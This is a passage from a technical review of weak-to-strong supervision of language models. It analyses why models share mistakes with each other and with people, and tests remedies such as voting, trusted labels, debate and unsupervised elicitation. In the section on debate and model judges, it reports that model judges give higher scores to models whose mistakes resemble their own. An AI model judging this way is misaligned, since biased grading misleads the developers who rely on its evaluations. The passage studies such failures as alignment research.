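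*ADAGE* (2026) has the same problem in a test of proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. Even in Amharic, where its 14 models scored close to chance, more than 50% of the failing models' choices fell on the most popular wrong option. The paper compares this with 33% for an even spread, but ten models choosing at random among the wrong options would reach 49%. Unless the Amharic figure is far above 50%, it is weak evidence that the models share a weakness.

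Forecasting errors need a similar correction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions. Their errors, the forecast probability minus the outcome, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But errors calculated this way tend to correlate because the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast. If yes and no were equally common, and two forecasters made guesses unrelated to each other or to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 25 points, their errors would still correlate at 0.80. Real forecasts contain information, which changes this baseline, but it would not be zero.

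*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a more careful baseline. Tieman and Markou ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong option. They counted the pair's agreement as excess only if it was higher than those estimates predict.

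Models still made the same mistakes more often than chance predicts, with an average score of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. For example, if two models are each wrong 30% of the time, and two wrong models would pick the same wrong option half the time by chance, they would share a wrong answer on 9% of the questions where at least one is wrong. With a score of 0.14, they would do so on about 22%.

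This baseline still assumes that the two models miss questions independently, so part of the excess could come from questions that are hard for both. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines how often two models fail together with whether they choose the same wrong answer.

### Why models share mistakes

Errors in the answer key explain some of the most extreme agreement but probably little of the rest. In Bradley's data, the questions that both models in a typical pair missed made up more than a third of the test, while nearly all the models gave the same wrong answer on only a handful.

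Plausible wrong options could account for much more of the agreement. If one option on each question attracted three quarters of the models that err, unrelated models would agree about as often as the average pair on Helm. People can often predict which options will mislead a model. For *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, human question designers marked the wrong answers they thought were strongest. Models rated these above the correct answer about two thirds of the time.

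A model's preference for a wrong answer may have little to do with the question. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without the passages, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. He then removed the questions too, and the model still strongly preferred particular answers, sometimes the same ones as before. Models may prefer an option because its wording is typical of correct answers, or because their pretraining text repeats the false claim it makes.

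Small models can also favour particular answer letters. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference followed the letter rather than the answer. Most of it came from one model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. *ADAGE* describes an even smaller model that chose option D 89.6% of the time. A weak supervisor of this size could make many errors that a larger model's prior doesn't share, and reordering the options would expose them.

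Kim and colleagues' regression gives a rough estimate of how much common origin contributes to shared errors. On Hugging Face, having the same developer adds 6.6 points to agreement when both models are wrong, and having the same architecture adds 7.6 points. Pairs that share neither still agree 40% of the time when both are wrong, 27 points above random choice. The architecture figure probably overstates the effect of the network's design, because many models on the leaderboard were fine-tuned from someone else's, so two models with the same architecture may also share pretrained weights and pretraining text. Goel and colleagues' preliminary look at Mamba, which isn't a standard transformer, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

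Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they gave the same answers and found that the groups reflected ability rather than developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this measure includes shared correct answers. Gemini was 90.5% accurate and Opus 86.9%, so they had to agree on at least 77% of the questions, and the grouping is weak evidence of whether they make the same mistakes.

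Distillation is harder to detect because developers often don't disclose it. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two. A Llama model with image input and a related text-only model agreed on 97%. The near-perfect match between the Google and Writer models suggests they have a common origin, but doesn't show what it is. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this problem, but distillation between companies could still be a cause of their trend.

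Tieman and Markou tried to infer from models' writing whether they had common origins. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, after removing the effect of which characters each model uses. On all ten benchmarks, pairs whose writing had less structure in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation. Even the pairs with the least similar writing shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

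Shared pretraining text would explain why models with different developers and architectures make the same mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training corpora contain many factual errors, which base models can reproduce, and that later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If so, surveys of finished models understate how often a pretrained prior repeats popular falsehoods, and how much its errors overlap with those of a supervisor that repeats them too.

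Some evidence suggests that training after pretraining affects which mistakes models share. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy more clearly among instruction-tuned models than among base models. In Bradley's survey, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B made mistakes unlike those of any other model, but the base version did not stand out. Since the two versions share their pretraining, later training must have changed which mistakes the model makes, unless the test recorded their answers differently.

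These surveys show that a common developer or architecture accounts for only part of the overlap. None of them varies the pretraining text while holding everything else constant, so they can't show how much of the rest comes from shared text, undisclosed distillation, or questions that are hard for any model. They also can't show whether training on different text would reduce the overlap.

### Comparing models with people

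Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers made very similar mistakes whatever their architecture, but those mistakes overlapped with people's only a little more than expected by chance. Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 follow-up that found an early trend of models trained on more data making mistakes more like people's.

Language models learn from what people write, so their mistakes could resemble human ones. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option questions from educational tests, each answered by at least 50 students, who were right 60.5% of the time on average. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49% and 59% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random among the three wrong answers. Model size made little difference, although the highest figures came from larger models.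 A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters chose the students' most common wrong answer 52% of the time.

A model is more likely to make students' most common mistake than to make the same mistake as a particular student. In the paper's illustration, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so a student who is wrong picks the most common one only 46% of the time. When Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model was wrong, it chose the students' first, second and third most common mistakes 56%, 29% and 15% of the time. If both the student and the model were wrong, they would give the same answer about 38% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected by chance. If 70% of the students who erred made the most common mistake, the student and the model would agree 46% of the time.

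That is below the 60% that Kim and colleagues found between pairs of models on Helm, though the questions and models differ. A panel of people voting on each label would be closer to the most common human answer than any one person, so its mistakes could overlap more with the model's. The study also doesn't report whether models and students missed the same questions, which a developer would need to know to estimate the share of correctable errors.

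The overlap between models' errors and people's also depends on the prompt format, as the overlap between different models' errors does. When a model saw all the options and chose a letter, the probabilities it gave to wrong options correlated at 0.28 to 0.37 with how often students chose them. When it rated the text of each option separately, the correlation was only 0.13 to 0.18.

In an annotation study, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions, and labelled 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. The models' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.64 on average. Amazon's Nova Pro correlated with the human labels at 0.73, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at 0.46. The models' errors, measured as their ratings minus the human ones, correlated at about 0.65. Subtracting the same human rating from every model's score creates some of this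 correlation, just as the shared outcomes did in the forecasting study. If a human rating was unusual, every model would appear to make the same mistake.

None of these studies reports how often a person and a base model's prior are both wrong on the same language questions. That rate would be the most direct measure of error overlap for human supervision. Existing data on students' answers could supply the human side of the comparison.

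### Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues have two worries about their analogy between small models supervising strong ones and humans supervising future models, and both bear on overlap in errors. The first, which they call imitation saliency, is that future models may easily copy human mistakes because they have had so much practice predicting people. The strong models in their experiments had no comparable practice predicting small models' output, which may have made the supervisors' mistakes unusually hard to copy.

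Imitation saliency means a strong model can imitate more of its supervisor's errors, but it doesn't mean the model shares them. A model could predict that most people will choose the false explanation of how an aeroplane wing works and still give the correct one when asked, so the error would be correctable.

The distinction doesn't hold if the prior is a prediction of what people would write. A base model learns to continue text, so when a prompt resembles a web forum, its most likely answer may be the one most forum users would give. If that answer is wrong, the experimenter would record a human mistake as the model's prior, and an anchor to that prior would keep the student close to the mistake.

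The second worry is pretraining leakage, meaning that the pretraining text already contains examples of people doing the test tasks. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in their SciQ dataset appeared in the pretraining data in some form. There would be no such examples of capabilities beyond human level, so models would have to acquire them in other ways, such as reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, and prompting is the most direct way to read the prior.

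Leakage therefore makes the prior look more accurate than it would be on new kinds of tasks. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and its mistakes are independent of the prior's. If the prior is 80% accurate, an anchor helps when, among cases where the two disagree, it corrects the supervisor's mistakes at more than 0.58 times the rate at which it spoils the supervisor's correct answers. If the prior is only 60% accurate without leakage, the ratio of those rates must exceed 1.56. An anchor that treats all disagreements alike has a ratio of 1, so it would help in the first case and do harm in the second, even though the two models' mistakes are independent in both.

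Leakage of human answers into pretraining text could increase or decrease the errors that a model's prior shares with human supervisors. The leaked text contains human mistakes, so removing it could make the prior's mistakes less like the supervisors'. But this would also remove correct answers and rebuttals of wrong ones. On tasks that nobody has solved, the model and its supervisors would probably both make more mistakes, and it is unknown whether more of those mistakes would coincide. Tasks with many written human answers are the easiest to test, but testing them can't answer this question.

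In an image experiment without leakage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise a pretrained model that had never seen a class label. The student still beat AlexNet, which shows that weak labels can bring out an ability the student has never seen people demonstrate. Because the supervisor was AlexNet, the experiment doesn't measure how much the student's mistakes overlap with people's. Burns and colleagues suggest having children about eight or nine years old supervise today's strongest models. If the experimenter also recorded each model's answers before training, such a study could measure how many of the children's mistakes the model's prior already shares.

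## Tests of ways to reduce the overlap

Reducing shared errors requires information that neither the weak supervisor nor the pretrained prior has, such as a differently trained model's answers, new text, or a fact that someone can check. Most tests of remedies measure only the student's final accuracy, which doesn't show whether the remedy added such information.

### A supervisor with a different training history

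In their image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise linear probes on two models from the DINO family, which had been pretrained without class labels. They trained the probes on 40,000 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had labelled and tested them on another 10,000.

| | DINO ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-B/8 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the supervisor | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
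| Student trained on true labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Performance gap recovered | 0.58 | 0.42 |

DINO gives no answers until someone trains a probe on it, so it has no prior answers that could match AlexNet's mistakes or that an anchor could use. The experiment therefore excludes shared errors by design and shows how much harm a supervisor's mistakes can do without them. The stronger student finished 10.7 points below its ceiling, and only half a point above the weaker student's ceiling. AlexNet mislabels about 43% of the photographs, or roughly 17 of the 40 training photographs in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A student would mostly average out mistakes that follow no pattern, as with random flips. The size of the loss therefore suggests that AlexNet's mistakes follow patterns that a probe can learn, such as confusing similar breeds of dog, although random noise would also do some harm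 with so few photographs per class.

The training histories of AlexNet and DINO also overlap, because DINO learned from the same ImageNet training photographs, only without the labels. Burns and colleagues had no control, such as an equally accurate supervisor built on DINO's own features, so the experiment can't show how much the difference in training history helped.

For language models, the closest evidence comes from pairs of models from different developers. Goel and colleagues combined four model families in their 12 pairs, but similarity varied little between pairs on the same task. Different developers probably use much of the same web text, so this doesn't test a supervisor that learned from different text. A direct test would compare two equally accurate supervisors, one pretrained on the student's text and the other on different text, such as text in another language.

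A less accurate supervisor could be more useful if its mistakes overlap less with the prior's. In the four-group calculation with the 80% prior and the selective anchor, a 70% accurate supervisor with the halfway overlap leaves the student at 81.5% accuracy. A 65% accurate supervisor whose mistakes are independent of the prior's would leave the student at 83.5%, and an independent supervisor would match the 81.5% result at about 58% accuracy. This comparison assumes that the anchor stays equally selective with a worse supervisor, which may not be true.

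### Several supervisors

A developer could instead combine the labels of several supervisors, for example by majority vote. On the closed questions in Manrique and colleagues' test of Colombian law, the 15 models were 75% accurate on average. A majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions if the models' mistakes had been independent, but it was right on 84.3%. Four of the models beat the vote, and the best scored 90.5%.

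At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% is almost no evidence of what the models know. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless take it to mean that the models collectively know the answers but that no vote can recover them.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compares voting by nine models from seven families with a better baseline, nine simulated judges whose mistakes are independent. Its author asked the models to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The simulated judges had the same error rates as the models at each level of difficulty.

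| Dataset | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote of independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three labels) | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI (three labels) | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI (two labels) | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent models, by the formula for that number. With the correlations measured on MNLI, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed on an MNLI item, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the more than 99.9% expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates by the latent-class method, closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent vote, even with the right answers available. On MNLI, that is less than 2.5 percentage points.

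Both studies needed true answers to identify the best model. A developer without those answers would have to guess which model was best, and on the Colombian questions the vote beat the average model by about 10 points. Voting can therefore produce better weak labels, but it mostly removes the mistakes that supervisors make separately and keeps the ones they share.

To see how this affects anchoring, suppose every supervisor and the prior share a misconception that covers 10% of yes-or-no questions. Suppose also that their errors on the other questions are independent, and that overall each supervisor is 70% accurate and the prior is 80% accurate.

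| | Labels from one supervisor | Majority of nine supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 70% | 87% |
| Label and prior both wrong | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| Share of wrong labels that the prior could correct | 59% | 19% |
| Selectivity an anchor needs (H/C) | 0.44 | 4.0 |

Voting makes the labels much better but the anchor almost useless. An anchor that helped with one supervisor's labels would now do harm unless it corrected errors at four times the rate at which it made right answers wrong. Voting also removes errors that a student would partly average out by itself, so it may improve the student less than it improves the labels.

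*EnsemW2S* (2025) trains several weak models in turn on data of human-level difficulty. To write labels for a strong student, it combines the models token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) instead of taking a vote on their finished answers. It reports significant improvements on both familiar and unfamiliar data. These could come largely from cancelling the weak models' separate mistakes, so they don't show whether the shared ones decreased.

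Li and Cai give an exact condition for when one more supervisor helps a linear student. Treat errors as arrows, and keep only the part of each error that the student can represent. Let E be the error of the best mixture so far and e the newcomer's error. Adding the newcomer with some positive weight reduces the student's error if and only if

⟨E, e⟩ < ‖E‖²,

where the left side is the inner product, which measures how far e points in the same direction as E. Suppose E is a shared misconception of size 1. A newcomer that holds the misconception just as strongly has an inner product of 1, so it can't help. A newcomer that holds it half as strongly, but also makes an unrelated error of size 2, has an inner product of 0.5. It helps, although its total squared error is 4.25 against the current 1. The best mixture gives it a weight of about 12% and lowers the squared error to 0.94. A developer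 who ranked supervisors by accuracy would have rejected it.

### A few trusted labels

Finding such a new supervisor requires some trusted labels, though not many if they are used only to set the weights. In Li and Cai's analysis, the extra error from choosing the weights imperfectly is about σ²k/n, where σ² is the noise in the trusted labels, k is one less than the number of supervisors and n is the number of trusted labels.

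Their formulas also show how to trade many poor labels against a few good ones. For data that follow a Gaussian distribution, training on the best mixture of supervisors leaves an error of

R + (σ² + R)k / (n − k − 1),

where R is the error that remains with ideal weights. Training on the trusted labels alone leaves at least σ²d/n, where d is roughly the number of separate quantities the student has to learn. (Both leave out the error that the student would make even with unlimited true labels.) With σ² = 1, five supervisors, R = 0.05 and d = 100, the comparison is as follows.

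| Trusted labels | Best mixture of weak supervisors | Trusted labels alone (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| 2,000 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 0.051 | 0.020 |

The weak supervisors help the student a lot when there are 500 trusted labels, but they hold it back when there are more than about 2,000. An error that all the supervisors share is usually part of R, and using extra labels to choose weights doesn't reduce R. Correcting a shared error requires training the student directly on the trusted labels. Li and Cai checked their theory only on synthetic data, and it doesn't cover a combined method that uses the weak labels first and then trains on the trusted ones.

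Burns and colleagues came close to such a method when they trained a model on weak labels and then fitted a probe to true labels. They used true labels freely, however, and didn't test how few would be enough.

Random sampling can miss a shared misconception. If it affects one narrow topic that makes up 1% of the questions, 100 randomly chosen trusted labels have a 37% chance of including no question from that topic, and 300 have a 5% chance. Choosing the questions deliberately is better, but which ones to choose depends on the aim. In the halfway case, if a developer follows the prior wherever it disagrees with the supervisor, 29% of the labels used on disagreements would find a wrong answer, compared with 17% of those used on agreements. A developer with a small number of labels would therefore fix more answers by checking disagreements. But shared errors on yes-or-no questions occur only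 among the agreements, so a developer who checks only disagreements will never find one. A predictor of bad labels like Uzunoğlu and colleagues' could direct the checks to suspicious agreements.

Trusted labels may also come from an easier task, where people can check the answers. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and rank them by difficulty, then trained models on true labels for the easiest 30% or 50%. The models did better on the hard questions than students usually do in weak-to-strong training. GPT-4's rankings were rough, and it tended to rate longer questions as harder, so some "hard" questions may have been easy.

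In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme version. They fitted a probe to true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, as they often would be in practice, no other realistic method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the number probe scored only 0.67. Because labels about numbers contain no facts about malicious code, they can only show which direction in the activations means "true". This remedy therefore helps when the model already represents the right answer, but it cannot correct a mistake in that representation.

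### Debate and model judges

Debate is a proposed way to improve the weak supervisor's labels. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, and the supervisor reads the arguments before choosing a label. Burns and colleagues describe such methods as complementary to their own approach and note that researchers could use their set-up to compare the two, but they did not run that comparison.

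Debate could in principle expose a shared error. If one copy of the strong model has to argue that air splitting around an aeroplane wing does not need to meet again behind it, it may mention wind-tunnel photographs that show the upper stream arriving first. The supervisor could check this and might change its label, even though both models began with the wrong answer. If neither copy offers evidence the supervisor can check, the supervisor has to rely on its own judgment and on how persuasive the debaters are. If the debaters choose their own sides, they may not disagree about a shared error.

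Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which is a reason for caution when the judge is another model. Nine models judged whether free-text answers from 39 models to hard exam questions were correct, without seeing an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. The judges rated single answers, so the size of the effect could differ in a debate. But a judge that accepts the mistakes it would make itself will also miss shared errors when a developer uses it to check weak labels.

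### Intermediate supervisors and generative fine-tuning

Burns and colleagues also tried narrowing the difference in size between supervisor and student. In bootstrapping, a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still. They used two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. On chess puzzles this raised the share of the performance gap recovered, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy had levelled off under direct supervision. Preliminary tests gave only small improvements on the language benchmarks and none in reward modelling.

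According to Burns and colleagues, several short steps worked better than one long one in chess because students there recovered much less of the gap when it was wide. A wide gap did not have this effect on the other tasks. The chain adds no outside information, since every model in it had the same pretraining data. Each step can remove mistakes that a smaller model makes for lack of capacity and a larger one avoids, but a misconception that all the models learned from the shared text would remain after every step. Judging by the Helm figures, the student's prior will probably also correct a smaller share of an intermediate supervisor's mistakes than of the smallest supervisor's.

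Generative fine-tuning changes the student's prior instead of the labels. Before training a reward model, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the base model to predict the text of the conversations in the preference data, including good and bad replies, without showing it which reply people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model used for comparison had received the same extra training. Stopping training at the best point, which requires true labels, raised the PGR further, to about 30% to 40%.

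This remedy may have taught the student things that its pretraining did not, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models. Burns and colleagues treat this as a possible leak and suggest collecting replies only from weaker models to rule it out. They also ran a version in which the supervisors received the same extra training, and the PGR still improved. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to have come from the student reading text that its supervisor had not. This result doesn't show that the two models' mistakes became less alike, and reading the same extra text could just as well have made them more alike.

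### Relying on the student's own consistency

Unsupervised elicitation fine-tunes the strong model on its own labels instead of a weak supervisor's. This removes the supervisor as a source of mistakes, but nothing corrects the mistakes in the strong model's prior.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method of this kind called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that maximises

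α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labels) − number of contradictions.

The first term is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. The second penalises labels that break a simple rule, such as marking two different answers to one question as true. The search starts from about eight randomly labelled examples and adds or revises one label at a time. It always keeps a change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck early on.

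The score comes from the pretrained model, so it favours that model's mistakes. Suppose that, given all the other labels, the model assigns an 85% probability to the false explanation of the aeroplane wing being true. Marking the explanation true adds log 0.85 = −0.16 to the sum, and marking it false adds log 0.15 = −1.90. If the correct explanation is also in the dataset, the method can't mark both as true, but it keeps the combination with the higher score, which would probably be the wrong one. The search can correct the mistake only if the other labels change which combination scores higher, for example if right answers to related questions about airflow lower the model's probability for the false explanation, or if marking it false makes those answers easier to predict.

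Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that this help from other labels can matter a great deal. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well with ICM as with true labels. The 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse with ICM than with true labels. Yet with a carefully designed zero-shot prompt, base models often did no better than guessing on the study's three benchmarks. A developer who measured the prior only with that prompt would have attributed many errors to the model, even though the right answers could be elicited from it. The result with true labels is also the strong ceiling, so ICM has not been shown to correct errors that the model still makes after training on true answers.

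ICM also did well on a task that people do poorly. When guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, human annotators were right 60% of the time, while ICM and true labels both gave 80% accuracy. But when the researchers made up a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the pretrained model favored such poems, whereas a weak supervisor's labels would have supplied that preference.

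Canavan and colleagues designed harder tests, in which the data contained a feature more prominent to the model than truth. They didn't run ICM, but they included a method that takes less compute and repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier predictions. Previous work had found it about as accurate as ICM. They also tested probes fitted without labels. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Irrelevant changes of punctuation reduced most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changes of tense by less than 2.

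On statements from a fact-checking website, the methods could label either truth or political leaning. Even when the prompt specified truth, every method except groups of probes produced labels that matched political leaning better. If common human beliefs were more prominent than truth, the same failure would cause the student to learn human mistakes even though no human had labelled anything. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent than truth, but they tested agreement with a character, not widely held beliefs.

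One repair combined as many as 256 probes, in the hope that at least some had found the truth, and another trained a probe on easy labelled questions and the unlabelled data together. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. The probes all read the same model's activations, so combining them can't add facts that the model lacks. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on mathematics problems that they mostly judged correctly. A selective anchor that relies on the prior's confidence would therefore have trouble identifying questions that the prior can't answer.

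Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, put some weakly labelled examples in a prompt, have the strong model write new answers to the remaining questions, and fine-tune it on those answers. In their illustration, a weak model answers as a pirate but wrongly names John Wayne as the star of *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 picks up the style from other pirate answers in its prompt but uses its own knowledge to correctly name Paul Newman.

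Their proof that this works assumes that the right answer is already among the strong model's possible ways of answering, and that the examples only have to select it. If GPT-3.5 had also believed that the star was John Wayne, the new label would have improved the pirate English but kept the mistake. Rewriting labels therefore also relies on the prior, and it works best where the supervisor and the strong model fail at different things.

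Canavan and colleagues warn that failures of unsupervised methods can go unnoticed, because developers need these methods most on tasks where they have no answers to check against. A student that gives false but consistent answers will pass every consistency test, so detecting the error requires information from outside the model, such as a trusted label or a measurement.
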